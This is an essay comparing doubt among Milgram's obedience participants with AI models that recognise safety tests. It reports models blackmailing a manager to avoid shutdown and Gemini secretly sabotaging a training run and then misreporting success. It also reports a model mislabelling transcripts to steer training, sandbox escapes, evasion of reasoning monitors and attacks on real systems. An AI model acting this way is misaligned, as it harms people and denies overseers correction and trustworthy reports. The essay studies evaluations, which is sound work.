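In a note that Russell found in the archive, Milgram imagined testing this by giving someone real shocks. Volunteers would get a large sum, say $100, after hearing that the shocks might reach 450 volts and would be extremely painful. They could do whatever they liked to get the experiment stopped. Milgram guessed that using real shocks would "make little or no difference in the overall experimental results". No ethics committee would allow this now, so the table is the nearest thing to a test. If we take the answers at face value, real shocks that everyone believed in would have cut obedience from 44% to 38%. Milgram's guess would have been roughly right, though his volunteers would have agreed to the shocks, which might make teachers more willing to give them.

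Russell thinks the argument is unnecessary. He argues that if anyone who continued while uncertain was gambling with the learner's welfare, the findings of Perry and her colleagues are no longer a strong criticism of Milgram. He describes a participant in the condition with friends and relatives who told the experimenter, "I don't believe this!" The experimenter asked why he didn't just continue, then. The man replied, "I can't take that chance."

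He wasn't unusual in stopping despite his doubts. Of the 289 participants who reported less than full belief, 138 defied the experimenter, including 33 who thought there were probably or certainly no shocks. So doubt didn't compel anyone to go on, and Russell is right that it doesn't excuse those who did. But Perry was asking why people continued. If some did so because they thought the danger was remote, then Milgram overestimated how readily people obey an order they think will hurt someone.

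De Swaan, whom Russell quotes, wrote that nobody in their right mind would believe that anyone could be "electrocuted in the presence of certified researchers" at Yale. The belief question was only about pain, so the 138 obedient participants who said they had fully believed could all have agreed with him.

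## What the session recordings show about reassurance and resistance, 2013 to 2026

Many obedient participants told Williams afterwards that the learner had not really been in danger. The Yale archive also holds recordings of the sessions, which researchers can use to find out what Williams had said to reassure participants and whether they acted as though they were reassured.

### What the experimenter admitted and what he denied

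The experimenter had two special prods, one about tissue damage and one about going on whether the learner liked it or not. In using them, he admitted that the learner might be in pain and might want to leave, and denied only lasting injury. A teacher who accepted everything he said would have believed, as the postal clerk did, that the shocks might hurt the learner but would not permanently injure him.

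Gibson (2013), in *The last possible resort*, transcribed parts of several sessions in which Williams changed the wording. He told two men that the shocks might be "extremely painful", which is stronger than the wording of the published prod. He told a woman whose learner had heart trouble that the shocks were "not dangerous", a broader assurance than saying they caused no tissue damage. She replied that the shocks were dangerous if they continued like this, and refused to go on after 210 volts.

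According to The Psychologist, Milgram also had the experimenter accept responsibility for anything that happened to the learner whenever a teacher challenged him. On Milgram's theory, this relieved the teacher of guilt. But it also suggested that the learner was in little danger, because a man who calmly accepts responsibility for an injury presumably doesn't expect one.

The form that the teacher signed before the first shock, releasing Yale from legal claims, could have had the opposite effect. Orne suspected that release forms had helped to alarm the volunteers in his isolation experiment, and a careful reader might have wondered why a memory study needed one. Russell quotes a note in which Milgram admitted that the form was for legal protection. The experimenter brought out the form while paying the teacher, and Russell thinks Milgram hoped the money would distract people from what they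 were signing.

Russell argues that Milgram wanted the shocks to seem real but also wanted high obedience, and that these aims conflicted because teachers who were more convinced would be more distressed and more likely to stop. Milgram therefore kept features that left some doubt about the harm, such as the wall between teacher and learner. The special prod about tissue damage probably worked similarly, by making the pain easier to accept without casting doubt on it.

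### Leaving the room

Gibson worked with recordings of 39 of the 40 sessions in the condition where the learner protests through the wall, and 31 of the 40 sessions with women as teachers. In three of the earlier sessions, all in August 1961, Williams answered a refusal by leaving the room, apparently to look in on the learner:

| Last shock before the visit | The teacher's objection | Time away | What Williams said when he came back |
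|---|---|---|---|
| 120 volts | He would not go on without asking the learner | 52 seconds | The learner "seems willing enough to go on" |
| 315 volts | The learner was "hollering", and how did he feel? | 36 seconds | He seemed "perfectly capable of continuing" |
| 180 volts | Were they holding the man prisoner? | 41 seconds | He didn't seem "particularly eager", but they had to go on |

On the evening of the first visit to the learner, Williams asked Milgram whether he should use the visit again, because another teacher, a meter reader for the water company, had just quit. Milgram told him to keep it for teachers who insisted on knowing about the learner and had already resisted the usual prods. If the learner had not yet demanded to leave, Williams should report that the man was willing to go on, although it hurt. After that demand, he should say that the man did not wish to go on but that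 they must continue. Williams didn't keep to these rules. On both later visits, he left before using the fourth prod, and neither teacher had directly asked him to check.

The visits gave teachers more reason to believe the learner was in pain, because Williams pretended to have seen him. They also gave teachers a reason to think the learner was in no serious danger, since a competent man seemed to have checked on him and come back unworried. The third teacher continued after hearing that the learner wasn't keen, so Williams had not persuaded him that the learner consented. This teacher may have needed only to hear that someone had checked.

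All three men refused again later. Gibson calculates that if they had stopped at the moment of the visit, the average highest shock in the condition would have fallen from level 24.53 to level 24.25, on a machine with 30 levels. That is a difference of about 11 shocks across 40 teachers. The third man gave seven of these shocks, and the other two gave about four between them. The reassurance did not last long, but these men had already tried to stop, and teachers who found Williams's calm more reassuring would never have made him leave the room.

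By April 1962 Williams was doing the reverse. When the woman who disputed the danger asked him to find out whether the learner wanted to continue, he said he could have no contact with the learner except through the microphone. So teachers with the same worry heard different things depending on when they took part. Gibson doesn't think this makes the statistics untrustworthy, because scientists routinely adapt their procedures and tidy them up when they write. But the variation does make the belief question harder to interpret, because two teachers who gave the same answer may have had different evidence about whether the learner was safe.

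### How hard he pushed

Gina Perry listened to 140 of the session recordings and thought that much of what she heard sounded like "bullying and coercion", as quoted by Smeulers. According to Russell, she found that in the early conditions Williams ended the session once a teacher had refused the fourth prod. By the condition with women he was much more persistent, and urged one of them to continue 26 times. Gibson identified five additional prods that Milgram never published.

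Milgram claimed in his 1974 book to be studying only obedience that people gave willingly, without any threat. As far as these accounts go, Williams did not threaten the woman, but he was supposed to stop prodding after four refusals, and she had to keep refusing after that. Russell considers it misleading to say that women obeyed as often as men, because the women were under more pressure.

The experimenter's heavy pressure also counts against the incredulity hypothesis, since teachers who were sure the learner was acting had little reason to resist. But those who needed urging might have worried about the learner's pain without fearing for his life.

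The social psychologist David Kaposi found much less bullying than Perry did. In *Please continue*, Kaposi (2021) tried to account for everything the experimenter did in 140 sessions. Williams used "Please continue" almost three times as often as the other three standard prods combined, and teachers nearly always went on. He hardly ever tried to coerce them aggressively. He also hardly ever tried to inspire them, which doesn't fit the idea that he was leading them in a cause, although Haslam and Reicher could reply that he had explained the cause before the first shock.

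The teachers Williams argued with tended to leave. His arguments may not have caused this, because he argued mainly with people who were already objecting. But the pattern suggests that most obedient teachers did not need him to talk them out of their fears. If they trusted him to keep the learner safe, that trust came mostly from his manner, from Yale, or from what he said at the start.

Kaposi gives the example of a woman who had just pressed the 405-volt switch. The learner had stopped screaming and didn't answer her next question. After a long silence she asked, "Think he's alright?" Williams said, "Please continue", and she announced 420 volts and pressed the switch.

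Kaposi thinks the phrase did violence to her by brushing her concern aside, and that its politeness kept her from noticing. Orne and Holland would say she took Williams's calm as a sign that the man was all right. We can't tell from the recording which of these happened. Her question suggests she had not confidently seen through the hoax, since she thought something might have happened to him.

### Arguing, asking and helping

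The sociologist Matthew Hollander studied how more than 100 participants resisted and identified six methods, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2015). Some people who went to the end used the same methods as people who stopped. The Psychologist reports that 98% of the defiant participants made at least one "stop try", compared with 19% of the obedient ones. The 19% is more informative, because a participant had to try to stop to count as defiant, which makes the 98% close to true by definition.

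Smeulers notes that Milgram's film of the experiment spends 13 of its nearly 45 minutes on a man Milgram called Fred Prozi, who desperately wants to quit but continues to the end. But if Hollander's measure is right, about four in five obedient teachers never openly tried to stop. Their silence could mean that they trusted the experimenter, doubted the shocks, or were too intimidated to speak up.

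Hollander and his colleague Douglas Maynard later used 117 recordings to compare the reasons people gave for wanting to stop. Dolan (2016), in *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light*, reports that defiant participants often said they would want the experiment to end if they were in the learner's place, or that the learner should decide. The man who told Williams that he wouldn't like to take such punishment himself made the first argument. To make either argument, participants only had to think that the learner was in pain and wanted to leave, not that he was in danger.

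Both obedient and defiant participants also gave self-interested reasons, such as the risk of legal action. Someone who fears a lawsuit must think an injury is at least possible, or want the experimenter to think so. Since some obedient participants gave such reasons, not everyone who went to the end fully trusted the laboratory.

Teachers who asked about the learner gave better evidence that they believed he was being harmed than those who only complained, because they wanted information and not just a way out. Asking also showed some trust in the experimenter, whose answer would be useful only to someone who believed him. But a suspicious teacher could have asked to test the story, as others did by asking the learner to tap on the wall.

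Some teachers quietly helped the learner, but Slater's experiment showed that such help is only weak evidence of belief. Researchers could strengthen this evidence by using the recordings to measure how strongly each teacher stressed the right answer, and perhaps how long the buzz lasted at each shock, and comparing these with the teacher's answer to the belief question. If teachers who said they fully believed the learner was in pain helped more than those who said they had doubts, their answers about belief would be more credible.

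### The rules that obedient teachers broke

Kaposi and David Sumeghy looked for another kind of evidence, how well teachers carried out the memory test. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, describes their analysis of 136 complete recordings from four conditions close to the standard one. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to:

1. read out the question;
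2. judge the learner's answer;
3. announce the voltage;
4. press the switch;
5. read out the correct answer.

Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation whenever a teacher left out a step or performed one in a way that defeated the purpose of the test. The most common violation among obedient teachers was reading the next question while the learner was still screaming. The learner could not have heard the question, so he was bound to get another shock.

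Obedient teachers always pressed the switch, but none followed the whole procedure. On average, they broke at least one rule in 48.4% of the sequences. Before they refused, defiant teachers did so in 30.6% of theirs, and several broke no rules at all. In both groups, violations were rare while the learner was fairly quiet and rose steeply as he protested. Violations stayed frequent among the remaining teachers after he fell silent.

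The gap between the groups may come largely from when people stopped. Defiant teachers gave a larger share of their shocks in the quiet early part of the session, when everyone made fewer mistakes. For example, if all teachers broke a rule on 15% of the first ten shocks and 65% of the later ones (invented numbers), a teacher who gave 30 shocks would average 48% and one who stopped after 15 would average 32%, though they behaved identically up to the point where one stopped. To show that obedient teachers were more careless, Kaposi and Sumeghy would have to compare the two groups at the same shock levels.

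The evidence for the rise in violations is stronger than the evidence for the gap, but the rise has several possible causes. A teacher might have talked over the screams because he thought they were a recording, or because he thought they were real and either couldn't bear to listen or wanted to get the session over with. Once the learner was silent, reading him the correct answer was pointless whether he was unconscious, had been let out, or had never been there. Petrova notes that we can't tell from the recordings whether teachers broke the rules because they were stressed, forgot them or were trying to cope.

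Still, the obedient teachers don't look much like Orne's cooperative volunteers, who did pointless arithmetic carefully for hours. Some of Slater's volunteers repeated questions that the virtual woman hadn't answered. If Milgram's teachers had calmly seen through the hoax and wanted to help the scientist, we might expect them to have run the test more carefully. But a teacher who had guessed that the study was really about the shocks might have neglected everything else.

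The violations are a bigger problem for engaged followership. A teacher who shocked a man to help research on memory should have cared whether the man could hear the questions. Many evidently stopped caring, or became too upset to act on it, just when they most needed the research to justify the shocks. Haslam and Reicher could answer that these teachers were committed to the experimenter, who seemed satisfied with their work. People under strain also do badly at things they value, so a botched test doesn't prove a teacher thought the science was worthless.

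Williams rarely corrected teachers who ran the memory test carelessly. Kaposi and Sumeghy argue that his silence let the memory study turn into violence with no legitimate purpose, and that this may have worked as coercion. A simpler explanation for his silence is that Milgram had given him prods for teachers who hesitated but none for teachers who were careless. Either way, teachers could learn from his reactions that he cared whether they pressed the switches, not how they ran the test. Some may have concluded that the memory study was a sham, and others that they had better keep pressing.

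## Language models that say their scenario is a test, 2025 to 2026

Milgram had to convince his teachers that they were hurting someone without letting them do so. Researchers who test whether an AI system would do serious harm have the same problem. They mostly study language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A model connected to email or other software so that it can carry out tasks by itself is called an agent. Researchers give an agent an invented job, set up a conflict and record whether it does harm. But a capable model can often detect that the job is invented, and its behaviour may then be a poor guide to what it would do in a real one.

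Philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything in the way the postal clerk does, but the experiments only need to show whether a model behaves differently when it treats a situation as real, as a test or as a story.

### The blackmail scenario

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and his colleagues published with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, in June 2025. They tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the models worked as email agents in simulated companies, with access to sensitive data and no human oversight. In one scenario, the model read that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an extramarital affair. It could then threaten to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

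The researchers made the better options harder to take. *anthropic made llms choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* explains that they gave the models business goals, discouraged them from discussing the threat with human co-workers, and left them an opportunity to reach their goals by misbehaving. Anthropic had already tried a similar scenario on its own model, Claude Opus 4. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* quotes Anthropic's description of that scenario, in which the instructions also told the model to think about the long term.

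Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the manager in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In an even more contrived scenario, models could leave the manager to die by cancelling an emergency alert, and many did so in at least some runs. The researchers said they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in the real world.

In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 was told to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the manager in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was a test. *Literature Review*, a summary on a personal blog, concludes that misbehaviour increases when models believe a scenario is real.

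That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data, because the researchers did not control what the model wrote. Every run began with the same scenario, so Claude Opus 4's verdicts on whether it was a test differed because of chance in how the model produces text. This removes one weakness of comparisons between Milgram's participants, who may have differed in compassion as well as in suspicion. The verdict also came before the blackmail, so it can't have been an excuse for it. But whatever led the model to write "test" in a particular run, such as a long passage on how improbable the emails were, could also have led it to leave the manager alone.

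### Why suspicion had the opposite effect

In Murata's comparison, participants who doubted the shocks went further than those who fully believed in them. Claude Opus 4, by contrast, did much less harm when it wrote that it was in a test. The difference probably arises because the participants and the model could infer different things from the situation being staged.

A teacher who doubted that the shocks were real had less reason to stop, and the experimenter still wanted him to continue. If Claude Opus 4 recognised a test, it could likewise infer that the manager didn't exist and nobody would suffer. But it could also infer that someone would judge its behaviour, and developers train their models not to blackmail people. This gave it a reason to behave well that seems to have outweighed the absence of a real victim.

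Both results fit Orne's account of demand characteristics. Milgram's experimenter openly asked for more shocks, while anyone testing whether an AI model will blackmail someone presumably hopes it won't. If this explanation is right, a model that recognises a test but misjudges its purpose could behave worse than one that suspects nothing.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes what OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found in November 2026. They tested whether six models respect warnings in a safety test, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, the models wrote that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

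The models' success depended on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it concerned warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. A model watching for planted instructions could easily mistake a genuine warning for one.

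Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. So the test ranked the models reasonably well but gave poor estimates of how often they ignore warnings.

The figures for real use also raise the worry that a model could mistake a real task for a test, like a teacher who wrongly concludes that the learner is acting. The model would then have less reason to avoid causing harm, unless it expected to be marked down for it.

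Models that guess the purpose correctly may be more common. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Aranguri and Bloom found in 2026 that, across models, voiced suspicion of a test often goes with safer behaviour. But we can't predict from that pattern, or from Claude Opus 4's split, whether suspicion will make a model behave more or less safely in a new scenario.

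### A test or a story

A model could also treat an invented situation as a story. Language models learn from novels and film scripts, and people often ask them to write fiction. In a story about an AI that faces shutdown and discovers its manager's secret, the obvious next scene is one where the AI threatens to reveal it. A model writing that scene as fiction would have no real victim to consider, and a convincing threat would be good writing.

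Treating the scenario as a story and treating it as a test both imply that nobody is really in danger, but they should affect behaviour differently:

| What the model takes the situation to be | Would anyone be harmed? | What seems to be wanted | Likely effect on misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Yes | Whatever its instructions and training favour | The rate researchers want to know |
| A test of its conduct | No | Good behaviour | Lower |
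| A test of something else | No | Success at the task it has guessed | Higher or lower |
| A story | No | A convincing next scene | Higher, if the plot points that way |

The last row is a prediction that the 2025 study can't test, because the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to choose between a test and a real deployment, with no option for fiction. A model playing an AI in a story might well have written that the situation was real, because it is real for the character. Some of the runs behind the 55.1% may therefore have been role-play. The same worry came up about Milgram's participants, but his questionnaire at least had an option for outright disbelief. The nearest option for Claude Opus 4 was "test", which does not describe a story.

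Common ways of measuring evaluation awareness don't separate thinking a scenario is artificial from thinking it is a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), a paper on how a model's own values affect its answers, used a grader that rated awareness from 1 to 7 and was instructed to count remarks about a "simulated environment" or an "artificial scenario" as signs of it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was likely fictional. A model might write that because it expected to be graded or because it thought it was helping with a piece of fiction.

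OpenAI prefers the broader term "metagaming", borrowed from role-playing games, for reasoning that steps outside a scenario's narrative, such as reasoning about what graders want. A measure of metagaming would miss a model that simply plays out the story.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, gives the clearest hint that recognising an invented scenario doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. The researchers put models in a fictional research project at an AI company. The project's leader had approved a training run that would remove a model's internal representations of its own states. According to the records, the agent had already objected, and the leader had overruled it and restricted its right to post.

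In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and restart it. It found that the program would load a stored file without checking it, so it planted one full of zeros. The training ran for three hours and changed almost nothing, and the agent reported a routine success. It admitted this only after the leader asked directly whether anyone had made local changes.

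Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes openly blocked or altered the run. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote most often that the scenario might be an evaluation, in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8.

These numbers are far too small to show that suspicion made sabotage more likely, but they don't resemble Claude Opus 4's drop from 55.1% to 6.5%. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that the sabotage and the suspicion both came from Gemini recognising an artificial scenario. We would expect similar results if Gemini recognised the scenario as artificial and took it as a drama in which an overruled machine fights back, or if it cared enough about the experiment to interfere whether or not it was real.

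### The charge that the scenarios are staged fiction

Critics think models behave as they do in most of these demonstrations because they read the scenario as a story. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in the essay *the void* (2025) that researchers who write such scenarios are in effect writing fiction about a menacing AI, then asking a program that predicts text to continue it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They thought researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to attribute human motives to what they observed.

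The blackmail scenario is easy to criticize as unrealistic. A real inbox contains thousands of dull messages, but the model received only a few, and almost every fact in them was relevant to the plot. The researchers listed as a limitation that this might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model was inclined to use everything it had been given. Orne and Holland made a similar objection to Milgram's laboratory.

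Lynch and colleagues concede some of this in the 2026 study. They describe their cases as early warning signs and stress that simulated deployments never perfectly copy real ones. Because they searched for failures and often adjusted scenarios to suit the models they tested, they also warn against treating their rates as a ranking. They chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not write that it was in an evaluation, but they say this is "far from enough" to rule out subtler awareness.

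Another reply applies whether or not the model believed the scenario was real. An agent with access to real email accounts sends real emails even if it is only playing out a story. If its instructions and inbox resembled a familiar plot, it could do harm without treating the situation as real. Lynch and colleagues point to a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

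The criticism is strong against reading the 96% as a forecast, because a single incident can't tell us how often such things happen and most jobs don't involve a secret affair and a shutdown order. It is much weaker against the claim that models will sometimes use threats when the circumstances suggest them. Milgram's critics could not concede the equivalent claim about people so easily, because a man who pressed the switches knowing that it was a performance had shown nothing about how he treats real victims. An agent that cannot reliably tell a performance from a real job poses a danger that such a man does not.

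### How often models voice suspicion

Researchers now report evaluation awareness as a rate, but they measure it in several ways. They may count how often a model mentions a test without any prompting, ask it afterwards, or look for signs in its internal activity. The results can differ widely even for a single model:

| Models | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0%, then 2.3% |
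| Claude Opus 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5%, then 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Wrote that the sabotage scenario might be an evaluation | 12 of 20 runs |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | The same | 5 of 20 runs |
| Models from other developers | The same | 0 to 2 of 20 runs each |
| Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice | 32%, 35% and 36% of audit transcripts |
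| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% of audit transcripts |

The figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites them from Anthropic. Opus 4.6 was nearly four times as good as Opus 4.5 at identifying tests when asked, but it mentioned them unprompted less often, so counting only unprompted remarks would have suggested that it noticed tests less often.

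Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had early access to Opus 4.6. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo said it could not properly assess whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaved as its developers intended, partly because the model was strongly aware of being evaluated.

Later models appear to voice suspicion of being tested more often than earlier ones. In the reports it publishes with its models, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more than its predecessors. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than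 in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Chow writes that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

These rates show how often a model noticed a test, but not how noticing affected what it did. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of that effect. The 43% includes any transcript in which the researchers' tools linked the awareness to a concrete choice. It would count a model that declined to do something harmful because it suspected a test, and also one that went ahead because it thought nothing was at stake. Milgram at least reported how many of the people who gave each answer to the belief question had obeyed.

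Anthropic said of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, that awareness of tests and reasoning about grading seemed to have "only modest behavioral effects", though it called them trends worth watching. There is some indirect evidence about the effects in later models. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and most were solvable only by breaking out. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of the tasks, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Test awareness rose from 35% to 43% between the two, so a possible but unproven explanation for the improvement is that the newer model had learned to recognize the test.

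But Opus 5.5 did it in only 3.3% of tasks, with an awareness rate of 36%, almost the same as Mythos 5.1's. Something other than awareness, presumably a difference in training, must explain much of the gap between the two models. The awareness rates come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why we can't decide how far to discount good behaviour from a rate of suspicion alone.

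In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently "whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed", a line that cheema quotes. Claude may say that it suspects a test, but Anthropic advises it to act as if the consequences may be real. Russell applies much the same standard to Milgram's participants who doubted the shocks were real.

### Written reasoning as evidence of belief

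Most of this evidence comes from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. That timing is a clear advantage over what Milgram's participants told Williams, because they explained themselves after the session, when they knew how far they had gone. Researchers can also run the same model through the same scenario hundreds of times.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can look for this with a probe, a simple statistical tool trained to tell two kinds of input apart using the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would score the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows only that the models' internal activity contains information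 that distinguishes the prompts. A model could register a difference in style without treating either prompt as a test.

When a model doesn't say its scenario is a test, its silence is ambiguous, as it was in the obedient teachers who never openly tried to stop. Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant and not always verbalized. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports the company's warning that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

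Asking a model directly whether a situation was a test can reveal a suspicion it did not state, but the question also tells the model that it might have been a test, which is the problem Orne saw in interviews. The 45.5% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can identify a test once someone raises the possibility. It may not have given that possibility any weight while it was working. The instruction to Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test raised the possibility before the model acted, and probably made it write "test" in some runs where it would otherwise have carried on without comment.

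A model's written reason for an action may also not be what produced it. Other researchers have found that models' reasoning can be unfaithful in this way, so Lynch and colleagues treat it cautiously and looked for a way to check it. They asked models to judge transcripts in which another model had refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". They told the judges that the company would use transcripts with that label to train future models out of such behaviour.

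Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, and it sometimes wrote that the correct label would teach future models not to refuse. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that transcripts labeled "compliant" would become examples to avoid, the error rate fell to 16.7%. This is good evidence that the stated reason influenced the labels. The model acted as if its labels would have consequences, much as the teachers who gave weaker shocks than they reported by telephone acted as if the learner could feel the shocks.

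The written reasoning was less informative when the researchers removed the sentence about training. Mythos Preview still mislabelled 27.8% of the transcripts, but in the cases the researchers inspected, the judges' reasoning contained no mention of what the labels might be for. It typically treated a refusal as compliance with some higher rule. The model may have misread the instructions, or it may have produced a plausible argument for a conclusion it already favoured.

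A model can also express suspicion in its reasoning without acting differently. One Claude Opus 4.7 judge wrote that the whole set-up was "designed to manipulate my training" and that it should push back instead of playing along. It responded to the suspicion by resisting the experiment as though its effects were real, like the participant who told Milgram's experimenter that he didn't believe it and couldn't take the chance. Someone counting such remarks might still record this one as a sign that the model had seen through the experiment.

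Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi predicted early in 2026 that later Claude models would get better at distinguishing tests from real use and mention it less, partly because it would be too obvious to need stating. The Claude models released that November have mentioned it more. But according to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought in some tests. If models learn to hide their reasoning, researchers who wait for them to write "this is a test" will have the same trouble as an interviewer whose participant says, out of politeness, that he suspected nothing.

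## Changing what a model takes to be real, and tests that reached real systems, 2025 to 2026

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote that its situation was real, but whatever led it to write that may also have led it to blackmail. To find out whether the belief itself matters, researchers have to change it and nothing else. Nobody could do this to a teacher halfway through a session at Yale, but researchers can stop a language model's run at any point, change what the model has read or written, and let it continue from there as many times as they like.

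Researchers can also change a model's internal activity. A model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond roughly to ideas, such as being tested. In activation steering, researchers strengthen or weaken one of these patterns while the model is running. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues did this in 2025, and the model then behaved less as it does in tests and more as it does in ordinary use, so its internal representation of being tested does affect its behavior.

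A model's disposition to please can also make it more likely to suspect a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, with patterns linked to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. This raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with patterns linked to scheming did. Models trained to be more sycophantic also seemed to get better at detecting signs of a test. Orne would have expected this, since the volunteer who most wants to help the experimenter has the most reason to look for clues about the experiment. If a more suspicious model also behaves better, its suspicion and its better behavior may both come from a disposition to please whoever is running the test.

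Researchers can also rewrite the scenario to make it more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, describes a way to find out whether models recognise a test by its task or by its surroundings. The researchers run invented tasks and records of real work through both a standard test environment and a more realistic one. In 2026, some tests became more realistic than intended.

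### Exercises that were not sealed off

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations while Anthropic was testing the models' hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Claude looked for the flag beyond its intended target and attacked the systems it found.

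Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which this happened. It wrote that Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This explanation in effect applies the incredulity hypothesis to a machine, except that the victims in these incidents were real.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had also found a fourth incident, from January. The four models had described their targets in different ways:

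| Model | What it wrote about the systems it attacked | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | They were part of a replica of the internet, and belonged to other contestants | It stopped after recognising a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
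| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were machines connected with the exercise | It used up its budget, having tried eight times to give up the task |

Only two of the four models wrote that their targets were simulated. Opus 4.7 had found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its instructions. When Anthropic went back to points during the attack and asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered that it was authorised to access the company's system 75% of the time, and it usually guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers.

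"Part of the exercise" can therefore mean either that nobody real is involved or that the real people involved have agreed to be. A teacher who thought the learner was acting differed from the postal clerk in the same way.

### Running the session again

Anthropic tested these explanations by returning to decisive moments in the first three incidents, changing what the model had in front of it, and letting it continue. Another model invented the replies from the outside world, so nobody was at risk. The results were:

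| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real, or signs that it was fake | It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating flatly that a host was on the public internet | It never continued by its original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
| Internal research model | Nothing | It stopped in 5.5% of runs |
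| Internal research model | Made the company's name fictitious | It never stopped |
| Internal research model | Put a sentence in its reasoning saying that the situation was simulated | It never stopped |
| Internal research model | Put a sentence in its reasoning saying that the situation was real | It always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
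| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It did so in 23% of runs, and mostly only read data |

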